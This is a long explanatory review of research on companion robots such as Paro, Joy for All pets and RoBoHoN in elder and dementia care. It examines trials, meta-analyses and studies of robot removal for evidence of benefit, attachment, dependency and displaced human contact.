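# Companion robots in elder care and what they show about dependency on AI companions

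## Companion robots, care homes and the meaning of dependency

A companion robot is a physical robot whose main purpose is company or comfort. Day centres and care homes (residences with staff who provide long-term care) began giving these robots to frail, lonely and often confused people in the early 2000s, long before people could talk with chatbots built on large language models. The common fear about those chatbots is that people will come to depend on them. A similar fear arose earlier in care homes, where residents had fewer ways to get away from the robots and researchers often observed them in person.

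### The robots

Most of the research concerns Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, began work on it in 1993 at what is now Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). He wanted a substitute for therapy animals, which many institutions keep out because of allergies, injuries and mess. AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* reports that 4,000 are in use in more than 30 countries and that the United States approved Paro as a medical device in 2009. *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity* (2004) had already reported on older people who spent time with seal robots at a day centre over five weeks.

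Paro weighs 2.7 kg, about as much as a newborn baby. Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), in *Social robots in advanced dementia*, describe soft white fur, large, long-lashed black eyes that open and close, and a neck, front flippers and tail that move silently. Sensors register touch, light, sound and posture. Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal* adds that the robot also senses temperature and can learn a name if its user gives it one. Paro squeals like a real seal pup but cannot speak or crawl. When a person with dementia hits it, it shows no displeasure, because its designers feared that an upset reaction could provoke a crisis. They did make it balk at rough treatment when used with a child with a developmental disorder.

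In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a research assistant handed Paro to one resident with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back fifteen minutes later to collect it, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. At the Madrid nursing home where Valentí Soler and colleagues worked, a therapist led the sessions. Nine to fifteen people with milder dementia sat in a circle while the therapist moved from one to the next with the robot, which wore a vest with pockets for flash cards and other props. They did exercises for 30 to 40 minutes and finished with a farewell song. Residents with more severe dementia had individual sessions with the therapist. The difference matters because a good therapist can cheer people up with or without a robot, which is why Moyle and colleagues left their residents alone with Paro.

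Paro, a robotic seal, costs about $6,000, according to Koh, Ang and Casey's *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (2021), while the Joy for All cats and dogs cost $110 to $130. These cheaper pets respond to touch and light with sounds and movements but cannot be reprogrammed. Paro's designers chose a seal because few people have lived with one, so few would find the imitation lacking. But not everyone wants a seal. One care-home resident in Bradwell and colleagues' *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* (2021) told Paro, "You live in the water and I hate the sea." In that study, 26 residents handled eight robots and toys, and the Joy for All cat ranked first and the dog second.

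The low price also changes how people live with the machine. A home that owns one Paro has to share it among residents, whereas in five of the nine studies in the review by Koh, Ang and Casey, users kept the robotic cat or dog all day, which gives a bond far more time to form. These cheaper pets are also more numerous. New York State's Office for the Aging had given away about 31,500 robotic pets by June 2024, according to ABC News' *How robot pets are helping seniors face loneliness* (2024). The manufacturer, Ageless Innovation, counted 750,000 "adoptions" in a 2026 announcement carried in Santélog's *Robotic Companion Pets from Ageless Innovation Reach 750,000 Adoptions*.

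Sony's robotic dog Aibo costs about $3,000, which puts it between the other two. All of these are pet robots, which look like animals, respond to touch and sound, and do not speak. Other companion robots speak. Pepper is a humanoid that care staff can program to lead mental exercises. NAO, a humanoid only 58 cm tall, talked and sang in the Madrid sessions from a script that the therapist advanced by remote control. ElliQ, a voice-operated device for older people made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations itself, about 30 times a day according to Entrepreneur's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*. A language-model companion, a chatbot or device that people use for company, goes further by holding open-ended conversations through a large language model.

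### The people who receive them

Moyle and colleagues cite studies from Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom in which at least half of care-home residents had dementia. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Residential aged care* reports that 54% of the almost 242,000 permanent residents in 2021–22, the last year with usable data, had dementia. The average age of residents with dementia was 87 for women and 84 for men. Of those with dementia, 47% had severe cognitive impairment, and only one in ten had mild impairment or none.

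Broader definitions of dementia give higher estimates. The Alzheimer's Society's *Facts for the media about dementia* gives 70% for care homes in England, but this includes people with severe memory problems. *A Nationwide Survey of Dementia Prevalence in Long-Term Care Facilities in Taiwan* reports 87%, including very mild cases, based on examinations of 4,765 residents rather than records. By any of these figures, the typical user of a care-home robot is quite unlike the typical user of a chatbot.

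Dementia erodes memory, language and judgement. A resident may forget by Wednesday the robot seal she held on Monday, or may believe it is alive. Dementia also weakens the power to refuse, in law and in practice. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves unless someone establishes otherwise. *Dementia and Imagination*, the protocol of an arts project for people with dementia, sets out the test, which requires the person to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. With a robot seal, the resident might need to understand that it is a machine and remember this long enough to decide whether she minds.

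A person can have the mental capacity to make one decision and lack it for another. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws*, a systematic review, describes an English study of 40 people with dementia. Only one could make a valid decision about treatment, but around a quarter could decide about admission to hospital. A care home resident who cannot consent to an operation may therefore still be able to decide whether she wants a companion robot on her lap.

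Carers may not heed a resident's refusal. They always have in mind that a behaviour may be "the product of dementia" and not a real wish, and *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* argues that this makes them readier to ignore it. A resident who pushes the seal away may be refusing it or may be agitated, and the person who brought the seal usually decides which. Researchers commonly get permission from relatives and look for the resident's own agreement at each session. Even so, a very frail resident may not be able to lift the 2.7 kg seal off her knees, whereas a chatbot user can close the app.

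### Attachment, dependency, displacement

People use the word "dependency" for several different things, some of them harmless.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a robot or chatbot, and it may be harmless or helpful. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 22 staff and managers at Irish nursing homes. One of them described a resident so possessive of her robotic pet that she would let nobody else hold it. The staff responded by trying to get more pets. To detect attachment, a researcher has to watch the same person over many weeks, not just for one happy quarter of an hour, and see whether she looks for that robot in particular or would be as content with another soft object.

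Dependency is reliance that brings lasting distress when access ends, or that continues even though it reduces human contact or weakens the person's own judgement. Valentí Soler and colleagues cite an earlier review in which agitation among people with dementia rose after therapy animals stopped visiting. This may be an example of dependency, depending on how long the agitation lasted. Some of the residents whom Moyle and colleagues filmed grew angry when the assistant took Paro away, but at the end of a fifteen-minute session this may have been no more than irritation. To detect dependency, a study must record people's state before the robot arrives, remove the robot, and keep measuring for weeks. It must also follow a group that never had a robot, so that the normal progression of dementia isn't mistaken for distress at the robot's removal.

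Applying the other half of the definition requires a record of what the person gives up. One Irish interviewee mentioned a resident whose attachment to her robot had disrupted her daily routine. The disruption suggests dependency if she was missing lunch with the others, but hardly does if she was missing a nap.

Displacement means that time with a robot or chatbot replaces time with people, whether by the user's choice or the institution's. Suppose a care assistant who used to sit with an anxious resident at four o'clock now gives her the robot seal Paro and goes to help someone else. The resident has lost company, whether or not she likes the seal or is attached to it. Moyle and colleagues advise homes to use Paro when staff are unavoidably busy and never as a replacement for their time, but a session alone with Paro would look the same in both cases. Telling the two apart would require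 counting human contact over whole days, in homes with and without robots and from before the robots came.

A robot can also increase interaction between people by giving them something to talk about and do together, an effect called social mediation. Bradwell and colleagues saw robots become a focal point among residents sitting round a table. To measure mediation, observers have to record talk between people separately from talk addressed to the robot. They then have to compare the amount of talk between people with the amount when the same people share another activity, such as bingo, since that also gets people talking.

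### How the trials work, and what they struggle to measure

Care home residents change over time with or without a robot, mostly for the worse. In the first year of the Madrid study, every group, including the one given conventional therapy, had declined in overall functioning after three months. Comparing the seal group only with its own earlier scores would have made the seal look harmful. Researchers therefore use randomised trials, which assign the robot by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck and a later difference probably comes from the treatment.

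In a care home it is hard to give the seal to one resident and keep it from her neighbour, so many trials randomise whole homes or living units. Moyle and colleagues assigned 28 homes with 415 residents in this way. Such cluster-randomised trials are less precise than trials of the same size that randomise individuals, because residents of the same home share staff, routines and noise, and so resemble each other. The loss of precision is measured by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of residents per home and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between homes. With about 15 residents per home and an ICC of 0.068, the highest that Moyle and colleagues report for any of their main measures, the design effect is 1.94. On such a measure, 415 residents would provide roughly as much information as 214 people randomised individually.

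How to interpret a benefit from Paro depends on what the comparison group receives. If that group receives only usual care, the benefit could come from the robot's motor and sensors, its soft fur, or simply a visitor with something new. An active control group receives something similar to the working robot. Moyle and colleagues used both comparisons, and their active control was a Paro with its robotic features disabled. If the working seal does better than usual care but no better than the disabled one, little of the benefit can be attributed to the electronics.

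Researchers report the gap between groups in a trial as an effect size. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how widely individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 puts the average treated person above 58% of the comparison group, and a *d* of 0.8 above 79%. Because every trial samples a limited number of people, researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated trials. An interval from −1 to 7 points is compatible with both no benefit and a considerable one. The trial may only have been too small to tell, but readers often take such a result as proof that the treatment failed.

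None of this helps if a study measures the wrong thing, and loneliness is especially hard to measure. Because it is a feeling, the natural way to measure it is to ask people. Van de Kolk, Huijsman and colleagues (2026), in *The development and preliminary validation of a multidimensional assessment scale for loneliness*, list the obstacles to this in nursing homes: failing memory and comprehension, reluctance to admit to something shameful, and moods that shift with the time of day and the company. The wording of the questions also matters. Rippon, Quinn and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of Loneliness and Isolation Among People with Dementia and Their Carers*, used two measures with about 1,500 people with dementia, and 79% did not rate themselves as lonely on a single direct question, compared with 65% on a six-item scale.

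Asking someone else to answer for residents also has problems. In *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied 726 residents of 50 English care homes, only 377 of whom completed questionnaires about themselves. Of those 377, 76% reported no problems with washing and dressing, while staff gave that rating to 14% of the full group. Part of the gap arises because staff also rated the most impaired residents, but residents still rated their overall quality of life well above how staff rated the same people. Staff also usually know who got the robot, which can influence their answers.

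The new scale from van de Kolk and colleagues, which has 14 short items with three possible answers each, may help. Residents with moderate to severe dementia could respond to it meaningfully with support, though it has not yet been statistically tested. Until it has, trials that report on loneliness will probably describe only the residents who could still fill in a form. For the others, researchers rely on what a camera can record, such as smiles, gaze, speech and restlessness, but a resident who smiles at a robotic seal may still be lonely.

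Three empirical questions remain. Do people feel better with a companion robot than with something simpler, and does the benefit last? Do they end up with more human company or less? Did they agree to the robot, in whatever way they still could?

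## Randomised trials of companion robots: mood, agitation and loneliness

The Australian trial by Moyle and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a robot does more than something simpler. In 2014 and 2015, they assigned nine care homes (138 residents with dementia) to a working Paro, ten homes (140 residents) to a switched-off Paro and nine homes (137 residents) to usual care. Residents in the two Paro groups received an average of about 25 of the planned 30 15-minute sessions.

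### A working seal against a switched-off one

Research assistants filmed each resident for half an hour before the sessions began, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the last session. During the ten weeks of sessions, the recordings in the seal groups covered the fifteen minutes before the seal arrived and the fifteen minutes with it. Coders timed how long residents showed states such as agitation, pleasure and anger, and the score was the change from the first half of the recording to the second. Each coder worked on only one group and did not know what the other groups received, but could see whether a seal was present.

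The working seal held residents' attention much better. Residents with the working seal scored 13.06 points higher on looking at it than those with the switched-off seal (*d* = 0.61) and 3.61 points higher on talking (*d* = 0.29). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they handled the seal or how often they used it to make contact with someone else. Interest in both seals faded, with the score for looking falling from 27.9 in week 1 to 20.8 in week 10 for the working seal, and from 14.1 to 8.5 for the switched-off one.

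Residents with the working seal also showed more pleasure at first. In week 1 they scored 5.51 points higher than the switched-off group, a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.59). The difference fell to 1.62 points by week 5 and 1.20 by week 10, neither of which was statistically significant. In the main analysis, residents with the working seal scored 1.12 points higher on pleasure than those receiving usual care (*d* = 0.20). They scored 0.79 points higher than the switched-off group, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.15 to 1.74).

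The two seals reduced the time residents spent showing no emotion by about the same amount. Even this finding needs some caution, because the switched-off group already differed from the usual-care group in the first recordings, before anyone had received a seal. Moyle and colleagues' results for the separate recordings also include 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

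Agitation fell by 3.33 points more with the working seal than with usual care, a statistically significant but small difference (*d* = 0.12). With the switched-off seal, it fell by 2.05 points more than with usual care. This suggests that roughly 62% of the benefit (2.05 ÷ 3.33) did not depend on the robotics and could have come from the assistant's arrival, having something new to hold, or the seal's weight and fur. The motors, sensors and sounds would account for the remaining 1.28 points.

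The 1.28-point difference has a confidence interval of −1.66 to 4.21. The robotics may have added nothing, made residents slightly more agitated, or accounted for most of the benefit. Agitation varies so much between residents, and from one afternoon to the next, that the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the estimate. Researchers would need about eleven times as many residents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.28. The 62% is just as uncertain. The switched-off seal achieved 71% of the working seal's advantage over usual care in week 1, did twice as well as the working seal in week 5, and achieved 80% of its advantage in week 10.

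The trial did not show that Paro was better than the switched-off seal. Paro beat usual care significantly and the switched-off seal did not, but the direct comparison between the two seals found no significant difference. The results do limit how much the robotics could matter. Individual agitation scores had a standard deviation of around 20 points, so even the top of the confidence interval for the difference between the seals, 4.21 points, would be an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations.

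Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks on a 14-item questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ between the groups. This need not contradict the videos. Three sessions a week total only an hour and a half in a fortnight, and a resident could be calmer for all of it without anyone noticing a change in her general behaviour. Many staff also skipped the questionnaire or filled in only part of it, and the published change scores cover 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps by carrying forward the last available rating, which can hide real changes.

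The videos also showed that residents with the working seal were angrier than those in usual care in week 1 (*d* = 0.20) and week 5 (*d* = 0.26). In week 5 they were also angrier than those with the switched-off seal. By week 10 the differences were no longer significant. When Moyle and colleagues went back to the footage, they found that a small group of residents accounted for the anger and did not direct it at the seal. Some were annoyed that the session had interrupted what they were doing, others that their neighbours kept handling Paro, and others that the assistant took it away. The researchers still list anger as a possible adverse effect, which seems right, since the interruptions are part of delivering the treatment.

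In week 15 the earlier benefits had almost disappeared. The only significant difference was that the switched-off group showed less pleasure than the usual-care group, which could easily be chance given so many comparisons. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be good enough when money is short. That is a reasonable guess, but the "soft toy" they tested was a switched-off Paro, with the same face, fur and newborn's weight as the $6,000 robot, so a cheap toy seal might help less.

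### Loneliness, and the person who brings the robot

Moyle and colleagues did not measure loneliness, and the trial people usually cite on it is much smaller. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomised 40 residents of one care facility in Auckland. Half attended hour-long group sessions with Paro twice a week for twelve weeks, while the other half went to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly more in the Paro group, and observers saw more conversation when the robot was there.

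The comparison was fairly demanding, since the other residents had outings, quizzes and discussions. But *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life*, the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, gives some reasons for caution. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively, and nobody in it was blinded. They named quality of life as the primary outcome, the main one for judging a trial, and put loneliness and depression among the secondary ones. Their published summary reports a benefit only for loneliness.

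The *p*-value for loneliness was 0.033, meaning that if Paro had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Because the trial had three psychological outcomes, a common correction would divide the 5% threshold by three, to 0.017, and the Auckland result does not meet that. The finding is promising, but the trial was small, and a caregiver ran the sessions for the 20 residents in the Paro group, so the robot may not account for the whole difference.

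An earlier trial, *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008), compared Sony's robotic dog Aibo with a living dog, a mongrel called Sparky. It divided 38 residents into three groups, as dvm360's *Robot or real* (2008) describes. One group had half-hour visits from Sparky in their rooms, another had the same visits from Aibo, and the third had neither. After seven weeks, according to Medical Xpress's *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), both visited groups felt less lonely than the third, with no statistical difference between the robot and the dog.

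The trial was too small to show that the robot was as good as the dog. With about 13 people in each group, it could have missed a difference between them as large as 0.8 standard deviations. Sara Kiesler, a professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic objection in Fox News' coverage of the trial. She pointed out that a person had carried the dog into the room, and that this visitor may have relieved the loneliness. She suggested comparing Aibo with a visitor who brings a stuffed animal, or just a candy bar.

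Moyle and colleagues later ran an experiment similar to Kiesler's, but measured mood and agitation. A similar experiment on loneliness would need residents who can still say how lonely they feel.

### Group sessions, longer sessions and cheaper pets

Jøranson and colleagues (2015) randomised ten nursing home units in Norway, with 60 residents. In one group of units, local nurses led half-hour group sessions with the robot Paro twice a week for twelve weeks, while the comparison units continued their usual treatment. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a review of randomised trials by Kim and Jeon (2026), reports that at follow-up, after the sessions had ended, agitation had improved by 5.5 points more in the Paro units than in the comparison units (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 11.0) and depression by 3.9 points more (0.4 to 7.3). Quality of life improved only among residents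 with severe dementia.

The Norwegian benefits seem to have outlasted the sessions, whereas the Australian ones had gone by week 15. One possible reason is that the Norwegian residents had a nurse and a group as well as a robot. Their comparison units had no extra group activity, so we cannot separate the effect of the seal from that of a regular half-hour with a familiar nurse. The confidence intervals also come very close to zero, and with only 60 people, a bad month for a few residents could change the result.

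Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, studied 30 people who lived at home in Auckland and attended day centres, along with their family caregivers. Half of them spent time with Paro in small groups at the day centre two or three times a week for six weeks, and each also had a Paro at home. The others did the centres' bingo, quizzes and exercises. During the sessions, the Paro group smiled in 82% of observations against 57% in the comparison group, and talked to staff in 47% against 26%. The difference in talking to staff is hard to interpret because a researcher was passing the robot round and encouraging people to respond to it.

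The results at home were less encouraging. Caregivers' ratings of agitation and other symptoms did not differ between the groups, nor did medication, blood pressure or the stress hormone cortisol, measured in saliva and hair. Depressive symptoms improved in both groups during the six weeks, then rose in the Paro group after the robots were taken away. The trial was unlikely to detect benefits of ordinary size, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of *d* = 1.15, which is larger than almost any effect reported in this literature.

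The caregivers' accounts are more varied than those averages. One gave Paro to her anxious relative in the mornings while she got ready for work. She reported that the relative was no longer distressed at being left. Seven people spent more than half an hour a day with the robot. Two others wanted nothing to do with it, at the centre or at home, and another kept switching it off.

In *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia*, Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2020) tested a larger dose of Paro in residents of three Australian care homes who had chronic pain as well as dementia. They randomised 43 residents to usual care or to half an hour alone with Paro five days a week for six weeks. Researchers who watched the sessions recorded fewer signs of pain in the Paro group, which also used less as-needed medication. Staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression showed no difference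 between the groups. Moyle and colleagues' trial also found a benefit in researchers' observations of the sessions but not in staff ratings. The lower use of as-needed medication suggests that something changed outside the sessions, but staff decide when to give such medicines, and they may have known which residents had Paro.

A trial of the cheap Joy for All robot cats and dogs found the largest benefits. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022, *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*) gave four care homes in Cornwall a cat and a dog each and let staff decide how to use them. Four other homes continued with usual care. Some residents held a pet for 15 minutes and others kept it day and night. The average recorded interaction lasted 3.9 hours, nearly sixteen times as long as one of the Australian sessions.

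Over four months, neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include anxiety, delusions and apathy, fell by 9.58 points on a 120-point scale in the homes with robot pets and rose by 2.76 points in the others. Depression and anxiety improved when the researchers analysed them separately, but agitation, communication and challenging behaviour did not improve significantly. Too few residents answered the loneliness questionnaire for the researchers to analyse the results.

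There are several reasons to doubt that the pets did all this. The care staff who rated the symptoms knew which homes had pets, and some had handed the pets out. The researchers randomised only eight homes but analysed residents as if each had been randomised separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The trial also began in January 2020, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, and 20 of the 83 residents who joined died before the four-month ratings, 15 in the homes with pets and five in the others. The researchers' enquiries suggested that the deaths had nothing to do with the robots, but the final analysis covers only survivors. If symptoms tend to worsen before death, losing more residents from the pet homes would make the pets look more effective.

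Bradwell and colleagues also report, based on staff interviews, that the novelty did not wear off over eight months. Moyle and colleagues' cameras recorded a clear decline in interest over ten weeks. Both findings could be right, because the pets in Cornwall tended to end up with the residents who liked them, while the Australian assistants kept bringing the seal to everyone on their list who would take it.

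Bradwell and colleagues describe another trial, by Wexler and colleagues (2018), which compared a Joy for All pet with human company. 80 older hospital patients kept a robotic pet throughout their stay, and another 80 had fifteen-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets had less delirium and loneliness and fewer falls, though no less depression. The unequal time with each companion may explain the difference, since patients had the pet all day but saw the student only for short visits.

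Few of these trials favoured robots on every outcome, and some outcomes were worse with robots. Liang and colleagues note that in the Madrid trial, apathy seemed to fall with Paro while irritability and neuropsychiatric symptoms seemed to increase. They also cite an earlier trial in which residents with Paro wandered more than residents in a reading group but had a better quality of life.

### Who responds

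The trials give conflicting results on which residents benefit. In Auckland, the day-centre visitors who consistently responded well to Paro had an average cognitive score of 42.6 out of 100, while those with mixed or poor responses averaged 13.0. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, reanalysed the 138 residents who had the working seal in the large Australian trial and found that less impaired residents showed more pleasure in week 10. In Cornwall, however, the residents who used the pets had worse dementia, with an average severity score of 33.5 out of 54, against 14.7 for those who did not.

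Part of the explanation may be who decided which residents used the robots. Staff in Cornwall often reserved the pets for particular people, especially once the pandemic made sharing risky, and residents who were still sociable preferred games and other people's company. In Auckland and Brisbane, the researchers offered the seal to everyone who had enrolled. People with mild dementia may be better able to enjoy a robot when someone offers them one, but also more likely to have other things they would rather do.

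Jones and colleagues' strongest finding was that residents who were severely agitated at the start were also the most agitated at week 10. They recommend reserving Paro for people with low or moderate agitation. The advice may be sensible, but this finding does little to support it. Very agitated people tend to stay agitated regardless of treatment, and the analysis left out both comparison groups, so it can't show whether Paro helps them less than it helps others. That would require comparing very agitated residents with and without Paro.

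### What happens when researchers pool the trials

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This should help in a field of small trials, but meta-analyses of companion robots reach quite different conclusions.

The most favourable meta-analysis, *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), pooled 19 studies of loneliness with 1,083 older people. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92). About half the studies used pet robots, and the rest used humanoids or voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Eleven of the 19 had no control group, so their results include any fall in loneliness over the study period, whether or not the robots caused it.

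The effect was larger in the eight studies with control groups, at *d* = −0.88, where a negative number means less loneliness. The published confidence interval, −1.71 to 0.042, must contain a misprint, because it includes zero while the *p*-value of 0.042 implies that it should not. The interval should be symmetrical around the estimate, so if its lower end is 0.83 below −0.88, its upper end should be 0.83 above, just under zero. A minus sign has evidently been dropped, and the correct upper bound is about −0.04.

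Even after the correction, the average effect could be anywhere from negligible to enormous. The true effects also appear to vary widely across the controlled studies, with a standard deviation of about 1.0, which is larger than the average effect. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous studies are better at capturing the robots' real benefit. A simpler explanation is that a few small studies with very large effects pulled the average up. One Turkish trial of a robotic cat with 36 dialysis patients supplied four of the 20 effect sizes in the controlled group. That trial is also the only study behind the review's findings that robots work especially well in hospitals and in Turkey. The similar finding for Japan is based on a single study of six people.

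The review also found that loneliness fell about 0.39 standard deviations more in institutions (nursing homes and independent living facilities combined) than among people in their own homes. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash attribute this to the limited opportunities for company in institutions, which is plausible. But people were not randomly assigned to live in institutions, and the studies in private homes also differed in their robots, participants and how often they had a control group.

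There were also signs of publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. The small studies that do appear are then mostly those with large effects, and a statistical test found this pattern here. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier, so few studies would be expected to report that result. That is true, but a dozen unpublished trials that found no effect would be enough to inflate the average.

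Kim and Jeon's newer, stricter review includes only randomised trials. They found 34 trials with 2,476 participants and pooled 20 of the trials. Loneliness was not among their seven outcomes. For each outcome, they calculated a confidence interval for the average effect and a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. They rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard scale of high, moderate, low and very low. The table gives the six outcomes that include older people, with positive numbers favouring the robot. The effect size is Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

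| Outcome | Trials (people) | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
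| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

Every average favours the robots, but only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms is statistically significant, and just barely. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, that result lost significance in five of the six cases. One of the six trials, by Petersen and colleagues, is unclear about whether anxiety and depression rose or fell with Paro. Its abstract describes the scores as increasing, but its conclusion describes stress and anxiety as decreasing. Kim and Jeon assumed an improvement.

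The first two rows of the table also overlap. All four trials in the agitation row are in the neuropsychiatric row too, and three of them contribute the same questionnaire to both. The neuropsychiatric row adds a trial from Hong Kong and the Cornwall trial of robotic cats and dogs, which had the largest effect of all (*g* = 1.05) and used the unblinded staff ratings. Without the Cornwall trial, the neuropsychiatric result is no longer significant.

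Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias overall, mainly because participants inevitably know whether they have a robot. Their review also includes trials of children with autism and children having medical procedures. Some of these trials are in the rows for depression and for stress and pain, so the average for stress and pain is of little use for judging effects in care homes. The agitation row, however, consists entirely of trials of Paro.

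Nichol and colleagues (2024) similarly found no significant pooled effect of social robots on depression, anxiety or quality of life in an umbrella review, which combines the findings of earlier reviews. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash acknowledge this result, though some individual studies had positive results.

These reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash examined loneliness, which the other two did not pool, and a robot could make someone less lonely without making them less depressed. But they also included studies without control groups, and loneliness was self-reported by people who knew they had been given a robot. The difference between the reviews could therefore reflect a real effect on loneliness, weaker evidence, or both.

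The reviews disagree about agitation mostly because they used different statistical methods. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents in care homes?*, found that Paro reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.61, and called this evidence of a benefit. Kim and Jeon got the same estimate from a different set of trials. But they used a method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials, to avoid the false positives that older methods tend to produce. Their interval included zero, so they reported no significant effect. The best single guess from both reviews is still a small to moderate benefit, and the later one does not show that Paro fails to calm people.

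Pooling the trials cannot show how much of any benefit comes from the robotics. For agitation, Kim and Jeon used Moyle and colleagues' comparison of the working seal with usual care, measured by the staff questionnaire that was missing for half the residents. Their average leaves out the switched-off seal. Even if more trials of the same kind made that average statistically significant, a care home would still not know whether to buy the robot or a heavy, furry toy.

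## Long-term studies: attachment and the effect of taking the robot away

The trials measured a robot's effects while people had it, and most ended soon after it was taken away. The few later measurements conflict. Depressive symptoms rose after the Auckland day-centre trial, but the Australian residents who had the working seal showed no clear harm. Those residents had only had short sessions with the seal, so they lost little when the sessions ended. A few researchers have left a robot with people for weeks or months and then taken it away, but all of these studies were small and none had a comparison group that never had a robot.

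### Thirteen people who gave back a talking robot

The most direct test is *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), in which Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues at Osaka University lent 13 people a small talking robot for one to four months. They questioned the participants when they took the robot away and again two months later. Eleven were women, and the average age was 83. Twelve lived alone at home, most with a visit from relatives about once a month, and the other lived in a nursing home. One refused the cognitive test, the Mini-Mental State Examination. The rest scored between 20 and 27 out of 30, so they were far less impaired than most care-home residents.

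The robot was Sharp's RoBoHoN, a 19.5 cm tall humanoid that sat on its charging station, moved its head and arms, and chatted about the weather, the news and food. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes the first five of these loans in more detail. The researchers programmed the robot to say good morning at seven and good night at ten, and to sing, dance or speak in between to start a conversation. Its replies followed fixed rules, and it did not always understand what people said.

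To measure attachment, Yamazaki and colleagues adapted a questionnaire about close relationships so that the statements referred to robots. It scores anxiety (worry about being abandoned) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness) from 1 to 7, and low scores on both suggest a secure bond. Participants also rated simple statements from 1 to 5, and a relative or member of staff gave their view of the participant.

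| Measure | At removal | Two months later | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance towards the robot (1–7) | 2.96 | 2.53 | 0.146 |
| Avoidance towards people (1–7) | 4.29 | 4.26 | 0.919 |
| Anxiety about the robot (1–7) | 2.30 | 2.82 | 0.136 |
| Anxiety about people (1–7) | 2.22 | 2.49 | 0.209 |
| Feels close to the robot (1–5) | 4.69 | 4.62 | 0.673 |
| Feels lonely (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.77 | 0.009 |
| Seems lonely to relative or staff (1–5) | 2.53 | 2.80 | 0.484 |

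Participants were more comfortable being close to the robot than to other people, both when they gave it back and two months later. Yamazaki and colleagues had predicted that attachment would last, and they took the lack of significant change as confirmation. That is weak support, because a test on 13 people would detect only large changes. The closeness rating is better evidence, because it still averaged 4.62 out of 5 after two months without the robot.

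Of the seven simple ratings, only loneliness changed significantly. It rose by one point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points, calculated from the *p*-value. The result would narrowly miss significance under a strict correction for testing seven ratings, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.007. Even after the rise, average loneliness was slightly below the middle of the scale. Relatives and staff saw little change, but from the start they had rated participants as lonelier than participants rated themselves.

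In interviews, nine of the 13 said they had been lonely for a week or less after the robot left, and three for a month or more. One said she had not felt lonely, though her daughter thought she had been lonely on the first day and then forgotten the robot. Those who recovered quickly mentioned housework, day care and visits from helpers. One woman developed an eye problem and thought about that instead.

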